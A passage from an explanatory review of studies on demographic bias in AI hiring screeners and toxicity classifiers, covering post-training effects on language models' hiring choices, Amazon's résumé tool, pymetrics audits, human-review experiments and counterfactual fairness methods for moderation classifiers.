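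bias = N(girl, arts) / N(girl, all) + N(boy, science) / N(boy, all) − 1.

In one example, GPT-4 labelled seven subjects "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven "boy", five of them in the sciences. This gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43, where 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a complete one. In another example, GPT-4 paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared, including ones about age and disability.

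Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-4's decisions by having it write short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. This task forces the model to treat the two candidates differently, and unlike in screening, nobody is rejected.

An earlier version of *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) also had GPT-4 judge one person at a time. GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions this way, but its ratio of "yes" to "no" answers for unfavourable assignments was still higher for members of marginalised groups (0.85) than for others (0.59).

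In the same version, a one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did the word association and the decision in the same prompt, so its word associations could have influenced its decision.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* tested models' associations and decisions separately, using Chilean surnames that signal social class, and found no reliable link between the two. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to guess a person's background, it gave high status a probability 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. Yet elite surnames made practically no difference to its scores for otherwise identical applications, in hiring and three other kinds of decision. Across eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the surnames' effect on decisions was 0.20,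 but this estimate is very uncertain with so few models.

The associations that Bai and colleagues found may not come entirely from pretraining either. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. When asked directly, the base model endorsed statements linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons 49.6% of the time, and the post-trained model did so 8.1% of the time. In the word association test, however, the base model paired "black" with the negative words 64.1% of the time and the post-trained model 91.4%.

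Sun and colleagues propose that the post-trained model interpreted "black" and "white" in these lists as colours, so its training against racism had no effect. To test this, they replaced the internal representation of the two words in a smaller Llama model with one taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. When the lists used typically Black and white first names instead, the large post-trained model paired the negative words with the Black names less than half the time (38.5%), which fits the audits in which names signalling Black applicants gained a small advantage.

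### Before and after post-training

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also reports that models from several developers favour women and minority applicants. It suggests that safety training may have overcorrected, and proposes testing this by comparing a base model with its post-trained version, or by checking whether the preference for women holds in male-dominated occupations as well as female-dominated ones.

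Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 20 post-trained models and nine base models on hiring choices in 177 US occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. Ten of the post-trained models were paired with their base models, and two of those ten shared a base. For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates from official data on skills, education and experience. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. A model read the job requirements and two résumés from different candidates, then answered "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 choices.

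The researchers used logistic regression to separate the influence of each attribute:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β₁ × (difference in gender) + β₂ × (difference in race) + … ,

with further terms for disability, qualifications and the order of the résumés. For women in the post-trained models, β was 0.119. Since e^0.119 ≈ 1.13, these models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, or about 53 times out of 100 when the two competed. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. All 20 post-trained models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but the direction for disability varied between models.

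The ten matched pairs show what changed in post-training. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, gives the weights before and after.

| Attribute | Base models | Post-trained models | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
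| Grade point average (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |
| General skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |

Wang and colleagues report these changes as increases of 396% in the advantage for women, 413% in the advantage for Black candidates and 152% in the penalty for disabled candidates. They call this the first causal evidence that post-training drives the demographic effects.

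The bottom half of the table complicates that claim, because post-training also raised the weights on qualifications, by between 235% and 352%. Base models are trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, and their choices here were close to random. Logistic regression measures each weight relative to the randomness in the answers, so a model whose answers are mostly random will have small weights on everything, whatever its preferences. If post-training only made the model follow the instructions, it would multiply all the weights by the same number.

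For women and Black candidates, the multipliers are only slightly larger than those for qualifications. Being a woman was worth the same as 1.2 extra years of education in the base models and 1.3 in the post-trained models. The multiplier for women is also very uncertain, because the base weight could plausibly be anywhere from 0.017 to 0.034, which would put the multiplier between 3.7 and 7.5. Most of the reported amplification could therefore come from models learning to do the task at all.

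Post-training made the models reject disabled candidates more often, but the disability penalty grew more slowly than the weight on any qualification. Relative to qualifications, the penalty therefore shrank, from the equivalent of 1.6 years of education before post-training to 0.9 years after.

The results by occupation are better evidence that post-training added a preference for women. In the base models, women had no advantage in the occupations with the smallest share of women (a weight of −0.002) and a small advantage in those with the largest share (0.052), the pattern expected from a stereotype learned in pretraining. In the post-trained models, the weights were 0.109 and 0.146, respectively. Amplification alone can't explain the increase from −0.002 to 0.109, because multiplying a weight near zero by four or five leaves it near zero. The data for race show no such clear departure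 from general amplification.

Post-training matters to an employer under either explanation, because the model's choices depend more on gender, race and disability after it than before. But the explanation affects the remedy, because if the model has only become better at the task, weaker post-training would reduce its bias only by making it less useful.

A better test would first make the base models competent, for instance by including worked examples in the prompt, and then compare the weights. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) partly meets this standard because its base models responded to qualifications, which explained 9.3% of the variation in their callback rates, compared with 1.5% for demographic attributes. Post-trained versions were about 1.1% to 1.5% more likely to call back Black and female applicants. This shift is in the same direction as in Wang and colleagues' study but is much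 smaller than a fivefold increase. Post-training was also associated with a consistent penalty for older applicants, whose callback rates were 1.2% to 12.7% lower than those of younger applicants, depending on the model.

Post-training may change other behaviour less. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how expert a model's answers were when the prompt assigned it a demographic group and an occupation. Post-training generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups much the same.

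### Why disability differs

Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments with human employers, in which disabled applicants got 41% fewer positive responses, Black applicants 32% fewer and women 4% more. The models' penalty for disability was much smaller, at 6%, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the employers could reject everyone, while the models had to choose one of two people. Estimates for human employers also vary, and Kline and colleagues' contact rates imply a shortfall of only about 8% for Black applicants.

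To find out why disabled candidates lost where women and Black candidates gained, the researchers looked at how the models used qualifications. Post-trained models gave all three groups extra credit for general skills and an extra penalty when a résumé showed no work experience. Disabled candidates got the least extra credit and the largest extra penalty. But at average qualifications, the credit added 0.037 to their log odds and the penalty subtracted only 0.015, so these two effects can't explain their loss. In the regression that includes the extra credit, the loss comes from a flat deduction of 0.091 for being disabled, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.050.

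Wang and colleagues examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. They used a language model to classify the 110,295 safety examples, which make up about 5% of the instruction-tuning set. Disability came up in 4.6% of these examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. Examples about how people see or treat a group covered disability 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Examples advocating a group's equality covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

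They also measured how stating each attribute shifted the internal activity of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 towards choosing a candidate. At the final layer, post-training made this shift more favourable to women and Black candidates and slightly less favourable to disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the change from post-training was least favourable to disabled candidates, as it was in a smaller Olmo 3 model and in Qwen 2.5-72B.

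A shortage of training examples is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it comes from only three groups and the training data of one family of models. A shortage of content about disability might explain why disabled candidates gained no advantage, but not why their penalty grew. A general amplification of existing biases could explain the larger penalty, since the base models already penalised disability. Retraining Olmo 3 with more examples about the equal treatment of disabled people would show whether the shortage matters.

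## What happens when employers use automated screeners?

In most studies so far, researchers chose the model, the prompt and the applications. Finding out how a screener treats real applicants requires records that employers and software vendors seldom share. The best-known case of a biased screener became public only because people who knew about it talked to a journalist.

### Amazon's résumé tool

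In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, citing five anonymous sources, that Amazon had been building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The work began in 2014. A team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés.

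By 2015, Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to ignore these terms, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

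Amazon has never published the models, the training data or any error rates, so nobody outside the company knows how heavily the models penalised the word "women's". It is also unclear what they learned to predict. Dastin traces the bias to ten years of résumés that came mostly from men, but that imbalance alone would not teach a model to penalise the word. If men sent 80% of the résumés and got 80% of the jobs, the word would not help to predict who got hired. The penalty would make sense if Amazon had hired a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones, or if the models scored résumés higher for resembling the typical past résumé.

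No one knows whether the tool kept any woman from getting a job. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. The story fits what De-Arteaga and colleagues found about proxies, but it is a second-hand account of an experimental tool.

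### One vendor and 4.2 million applications

Bommasani and colleagues had access to company records, which Reuters lacked. The vendor pymetrics gave them its data from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that did not let the company veto their findings. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants screened with pymetrics play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. The software does not analyze text. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

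The study therefore can't show how biased résumé screeners are, but it is relevant to whether hiding names and pronouns is enough to prevent bias. The games contain neither, so a racial gap in recommendations has to come from differences in how people play. The training method also rewards applicants who resemble the people already in the job, which may also have happened in the Amazon case. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before clients use it. Outside researchers confirmed this for the seven models they inspected, in a study that pymetrics funded.

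### How pooling hides adverse impact

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, no group fell below the four-fifths threshold. The classifiers recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.525/0.583 = 0.90. The company's own researchers had reported similar results.

US guidelines apply the test to each job, however, and pooling can hide a gap in one job behind the results for another. Take two invented positions:

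| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 130 of 200 (65%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 160 of 300 (53%) | 170 of 300 (57%) | 0.94 |

The pooled ratio looks harmless, but a Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing from the warehouse figures.

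The researchers therefore tested each position separately, excluding those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the disparity was statistically significant, after a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
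|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6% of positions. The last column is higher than the one before it because the flagged positions attracted more applications than most. If the classifiers had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed the screening, or about 7.5% of all the applications Black applicants sent.

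The researchers' news article, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), says that 26% of Black *applicants* applied to such positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%. The data also can't support the article's claim that the tools "increase racial bias", because they don't show how the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics.

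The paper also reports an average impact ratio across positions, which is 0.84 for Black applicants. This is below 0.90 partly because of the method. Each position's ratio compares a group with the group that did best for that position, and when there are few applicants, that group may have come out ahead by chance. Even white applicants, who had the highest pooled rate of these four groups, average 0.96.

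Gender alone made little difference, as only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. But when the researchers combined race and gender, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The combined test is harder to pass because it splits applicants into more and smaller groups and compares each with the most successful one.

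About 60% of applicants have no race on record, which left many positions with too little data to test for adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted adverse impact as a result. They probably did undercount the positions where it occurred, but applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't, so the measured rates could be too high or too low.

The data also cover only pymetrics' recommendations, not employers' final decisions. The researchers say employers usually reject applicants whom pymetrics does not recommend, but some clients received finer grades than yes or no. The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The records end in 2022, so they predate most of the language models in the audits.

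### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also followed people who applied to several positions screened by pymetrics. They call it *systemic rejection* when an applicant is not recommended for any position they apply to.

Some systemic rejection would happen by chance. If position j recommends a share s_j of its applicants, and the decisions are independent, the probability of rejection from all k positions is

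P(no recommendation) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k).

The average position had a rejection rate of 41.8%. If every position had that rate and decisions were independent, about 3% (0.418⁴) of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation. The observed figure was 10%. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rate, and the observed share of people with no recommendation was significantly above it for every number of applications they tested. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

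Pymetrics makes repeated rejection likely because it reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session can count against someone in later applications. Employers also shared 42 of the models, and anyone who applied to a second employer using the same model got the same score.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They treated résumés with the same name and other key traits as coming from one person. Of the "people" who applied to four jobs, 28.9% heard from no employer, compared with the 33.3% expected if employers had decided independently. Across all numbers of applications, the results were consistent with independent decisions. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in their own data may be a distinctive feature of centralised algorithmic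 screening.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Several employers judging independently would often reject the same weak applicants, which could explain some of the excess at pymetrics. The researchers acknowledge that without a measure of applicant quality, they can't tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

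The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, most of which had never screened them. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, but few people can apply for hundreds of jobs. When the researchers limited the simulation to positions that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

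The moral objection to this does not depend on race. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) describe a screening algorithm as a *bottleneck*, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and jobs it affects and the more strictly it excludes those who fail. They argue that severe bottlenecks can violate equal opportunity even when the test is legitimate, because every test misses some talents, and people who lack the ones it measures have no other route. On this view, it could be wrong for a hundred employers to use the same accurate screener even if one employer could use it fairly. The simulation suggests that pymetrics was a moderate bottleneck that people could get around if they were able to apply widely.

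### Do human reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

Many employers keep a person involved in screening. In a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. Wilson and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether human review removes the bias.

They recruited 528 people online to screen candidates for 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all with work histories that other people had rated as similar in quality. The fifth was unqualified, partly to disguise the purpose of the study. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose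 both men from one pair and only one from the other.

Participants first chose candidates without help, then with simulated recommendations. The moderate bias either matched what the researchers measured in the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had audited or was equally strong in the opposite direction. Under severe bias, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose both white candidates, based on 1,526 scenarios.

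| Simulated recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants, high-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

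When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from them. Wilson told the University of Washington in 2025 that people were willing to accept the bias unless it was obvious. But participants still followed severely biased recommendations at least 85% of the time, which suggests that even obvious bias did little to deter them. Some participants followed recommendations they rated as poor quality.

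Before screening, about half the participants took an Implicit Association Test, which some employers use in bias training. They seemed to make choices that fitted racial stereotypes about 13 percentage points less often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants, most of whom were not professional recruiters, had no strong reason to overrule the system. The results show how easily a recommendation can sway such a close choice, but not whether a reviewer would reject a weak candidate whom the software favoured.

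In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned more if the applicants they chose had done well at adding numbers or had repaid more money in a trust game. Some had help from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. Others had help from a "fair" model that did not use those two inputs, and a third group had no model.

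The professionals often ignored both models. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, despite a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They had slightly favoured women without a model but favoured men with the generic model, so a model's bias can affect decisions even when reviewers often ignore its grades.

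The professionals also had their own preferences, which the fair model did not remove. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones. The professionals followed the advice much less closely than Wilson's participants did, perhaps because the applicants in this experiment differed in age, education, income and interview score as well as gender and nationality.

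*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports more encouraging results from working recruiters. The study examined 58,765 jobs handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. A model that reads the text of the job advertisement and the CVs first offers them a list of 100 candidates, which they can review or skip. The recruiters don't see names, photos or gender.

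The table shows the selection rate for women divided by the rate for men, with everyone in the database counted as a possible candidate.

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| The model's top candidates | 0.699 |
| Contacted from the model's list, after review | 0.791 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted through a search made after reviewing the list | 0.876 |
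| All contacted for jobs where recruiters reviewed the list | 0.854 |

These ratios measure demographic parity across all occupations, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower them even if everyone chose fairly. The mix of vacancies can't explain why the ratio improved from 0.710 among the model's top candidates to 0.791 among those the recruiters contacted from its list, because both figures cover the same jobs.

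Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest lists. Their conclusion is less certain because nobody assigned jobs at random. Recruiters decided when to skip the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may partly reflect different kinds of jobs.

It is unclear how recruiters could correct a gender imbalance without seeing anyone's gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have been aiming for variety, perhaps without realising it. Alternatively, the model may have relied on proxies the recruiters ignored. Kaya and Bogers think it may have learned from the choices recruiters made before September 2021, when they could still see names and photos.

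The Danish recruiters also had more freedom than Wilson's participants. They looked at an average of 106 CVs per job and could search beyond the model's list. Many reviewers see only the applicants the software passed, so they can't reconsider the ones it rejected. The average pymetrics position received 2,404 applications. At about a minute per résumé, the pace in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, reading them all would take 40 hours.

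### How many employers use language models to screen?

The figures researchers usually cite cover hiring software in general. The estimate that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms comes from a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture, published before general-purpose chatbots became common. The Stanford HAI article relabels these algorithms "AI screening tools". Kaya and Bogers cite a figure of 99% for Fortune 500 companies, but its source is a report on applicant tracking systems, which also do routine work such as storing applications. Bommasani and colleagues note that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used products from one vendor, HireVue, in May 2023.

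None of these figures covers language models separately, or distinguishes employers whose software rejects applicants from those whose recruiters occasionally ask a chatbot for a summary. Applicants can't supply this information either. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Dastin in 2018 that suing an employer over automated hiring could be exceedingly difficult, because candidates might never know that the employer had used it.

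## Why do toxicity classifiers flag harmless sentences about identity groups?

Moderation classifiers, like many hiring tools, learn from past human judgements. Raters mark thousands of comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the classifier learns which words go with which label. Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, noticed that early versions of their classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the fault to the training comments.

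### A word that mostly appears in insults

The classifier was a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Dixon and colleagues compared how often identity terms (words that name a social group) appeared in the toxic comments with how often they appeared in all comments. The last column shows the frequency in toxic comments divided by the frequency in all comments.

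| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic:

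P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that the dataset Dixon and colleagues released has 868 comments containing "gay", and that 57.4% of them are labeled toxic.

A classifier can learn to flag harmless sentences about identity groups even if raters labelled every training comment correctly. People on Wikipedia talk pages often used "gay" as an insult, so the word was evidence of toxicity there, and a classifier trained to minimise errors will use it. The network could in principle have learned to tell insults from statements of fact by the surrounding words, but Dixon and colleagues argue that it had too few harmless examples to learn this. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so "I am a gay man" resembles them in length as well as in containing the word "gay".

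The researchers tried to fix this by adding harmless text to the training data. About 640 of the training comments contained the word "gay", and about 370 of those were toxic. Lowering the toxic share to 9.6% would require about 3,850 comments with the word, or some 3,200 more harmless ones. Talk pages don't supply that many, so the researchers took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were non-toxic. They checked 1,000 and found that 99.5% were. In all, they added 4,620 passages for the terms with the most lopsided counts, matching the balance at each comment length as well.

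To test the result, they filled templates such as "I hate all …" and "I am a … person, ask me anything" with different identity terms, which gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then added up how far the false positive rate for each term t was from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|.

The total fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead raised it slightly, from 74.13 to 77.72, so the drop came from the choice of passages, not the extra data. The classifier was about as good as before on ordinary comments. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, went from 0.960 to 0.959.

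Most of the variation between terms remained, however, and balancing the comments may help a pretrained model less. Steed and colleagues found that RoBERTa still treated the single word "gay" as toxic after they deleted every mention of identity terms from its training comments.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish a biased score from an unfair outcome. If a website deletes every comment above a toxicity threshold, people who want to discuss gay life are disadvantaged. If moderators instead review all comments before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner than others, and people who wrote about something else will wait longer.

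### The counterfactual token fairness gap

Garg and colleagues measured the same fault with their counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap, the average size of the change in a comment's toxicity score when one identity term replaces another. The score runs from 0 to 1. For each comment that contained an identity term on their list, they swapped in every other listed term and averaged the sizes of the changes. They then averaged these results over all such comments.

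Their baseline was another neural network trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They compared it with versions trained in three other ways, which are explained in the next part. The table shows each version's toxicity ratings for the sentence "Some people are …" completed with each of five words.

| Version | "gay" | "straight" | "Jewish" | "Muslim" | "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
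| Baseline | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| CLP (λ = 5) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

If these five terms were the whole list, the baseline's gap for "Some people are gay" would be (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94)/4 = 0.78.

The researchers used 35 of the 50 terms on the real list in training and held back the rest, including "Christian", to see whether any improvement would carry over to terms not used in training. They measured the gap on comments from a different internet forum, where people mentioned identity groups more often. They tested only comments of at most ten tokens, because a swap is more likely to make sense in a short comment. On harmless comments, the baseline had an average gap of 0.140.

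### Three ways to close the gap

*Blindness* replaces every listed term with the same marker, IDENTITY, before the comment reaches the classifier. The marker shows that the comment names a group but not which one, so the gap for listed terms is exactly zero.

Harmless sentences can still get high scores when the gap between groups is zero. Comments that name any group were more often toxic, so the classifier learned to associate the marker with toxicity, and the marker scores 0.54 by itself. As a result, the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61. With a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would flag one of the five sentences in the table, and the blind classifier would flag all but the "Christian" sentence, because "Christian" was not on the training list. The difference between the Muslim and Christian sentences was 0.42 before blinding and 0.45 after it.

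Garg and colleagues point out that blindness also can't handle pairs that differ in more than one word, such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", and that the classifier may still pick up on other words associated with a group.

*Counterfactual augmentation* keeps the original comments and adds copies with the identity terms changed to the training data. If a rater marked "Some people are gay" as harmless, the classifier also trains on "Some people are straight" with the same label. This pushes the classifier towards scoring the two sentences alike, but training never compares their scores.

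*Counterfactual logit pairing* (CLP) makes that comparison part of what the classifier has to minimise. For each training comment x, the program picks a random altered version x′ and computes

loss = J(f(x), y) + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|.

J is the ordinary penalty for predicting the label y badly, and λ sets the weight of the second part. The function g gives the *logit*, the score before the network converts it to a value p between 0 and 1. The logit equals ln(p / (1 − p)).

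For the baseline's scores on the "gay" and "straight" sentences,

g("gay") = ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.89 and g("straight") = ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.89,

a difference of about 7.8. The ordinary penalty for a harmless comment is −ln(1 − p), which is 3.91 for the first sentence and 0.02 for the second. With λ = 1, the first sentence therefore costs 3.91 + 7.78 ≈ 11.7, two-thirds of it because of the mismatch. The second costs 7.8, almost all of it because of the mismatch, even though the classifier has its label right.

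Training can remove the mismatch by moving the two scores to any common value. At 0.61, the score both sentences got under blindness, the penalty for each would still be −ln(0.39) ≈ 0.94. At 0.14, it would be only 0.15. The ordinary penalty therefore favours a low common score for this harmless pair, but toxic comments with the same words push the score up, and the pairing term doesn't favour any particular common value. In the experiment, a single identity word scored only 0.12 on average with CLP, compared with 0.54 for the blind classifier's marker. Garg and colleagues report this difference but don't explain it.

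The table gives the main results, averaged over ten training runs. The last two columns show how much the false positive rate and the true positive rate differ, on average, between two identity terms.

| Method | CTF gap, training terms | CTF gap, unseen terms | Difference in FPR | Difference in TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
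| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Augmentation barely reduced the gap on real comments, and it widened the gap on harmless sentences built from templates from 0.180 to 0.226. CLP with λ = 1 nearly closed it. For unseen terms, the best method only reduced the gap from 0.091 to 0.076. Raising λ from 0.05 to 1 made the gap for these terms slightly worse, so even the small improvement doesn't follow a clear pattern. The classifier seems to have learned about the 35 listed words and very little about identity terms in general, so a platform that relied on these methods would have to keep its list up to date.

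AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, but most comments mention no identity group, so worse performance on the ones that do would hardly change it. Among comments with a listed term, the methods that narrowed the gap let more harmless comments through at a threshold of 0.5, but also missed more toxic ones. Blindness and strong CLP also made the share of toxic comments caught more uneven between groups (last column).

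### When two sentences should score differently

Some of those misses result from requiring equal scores. In an *asymmetric counterfactual*, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", only the first sentence is commonly an insult, so a classifier that must score both equally will either miss the first or wrongly flag the second.

Garg and colleagues expected that swapping one identity group for another in a harmless comment would rarely change how the comment should score, because most swaps leave it harmless. When a comment attacks a group through a stereotype, most swaps make it harmless or meaningless, so the two versions should score differently. There are exceptions among harmless comments. In the researchers' own example, a harmless comment about "black power" changes character when the phrase becomes "white power".

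They therefore tried applying the CLP penalty only to harmless comments, so that the classifier could still treat insults differently. This didn't work, because the gap on toxic comments still shrank almost as much as with ordinary CLP. For the training terms, that gap was 0.241 in the baseline, 0.010 with ordinary CLP at λ = 1, and 0.029 with the restricted version.

This happens because the penalty makes the network's word embeddings for identity terms more alike. The average cosine similarity between two identity terms rose from 0.25 in the baseline to 0.87 with ordinary CLP and 0.81 with the restricted version, both at λ = 5. A network that represents "gay" and "straight" by nearly the same numbers can hardly tell them apart in any sentence, regardless of which comments the penalty applied to.

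To see whether this made the classifier miss more toxic comments, the researchers compared CLP at λ = 5 with the baseline on toxic test comments that contained identity terms. CLP missed 83 comments that the baseline caught, and it caught 20 that the baseline missed. One author judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual and that none of the 20 did.

Asymmetric pairs account for about a third of the loss, although Garg and colleagues conclude that the share is large. The other 56 comments were toxic whichever group they named, and the classifier should have caught them all. These comments may have been only mildly hostile, with baseline scores just above 0.5 because they contained identity terms. If so, a lower threshold would recover some of them but would also flag more harmless comments again.

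### Changing several words at once

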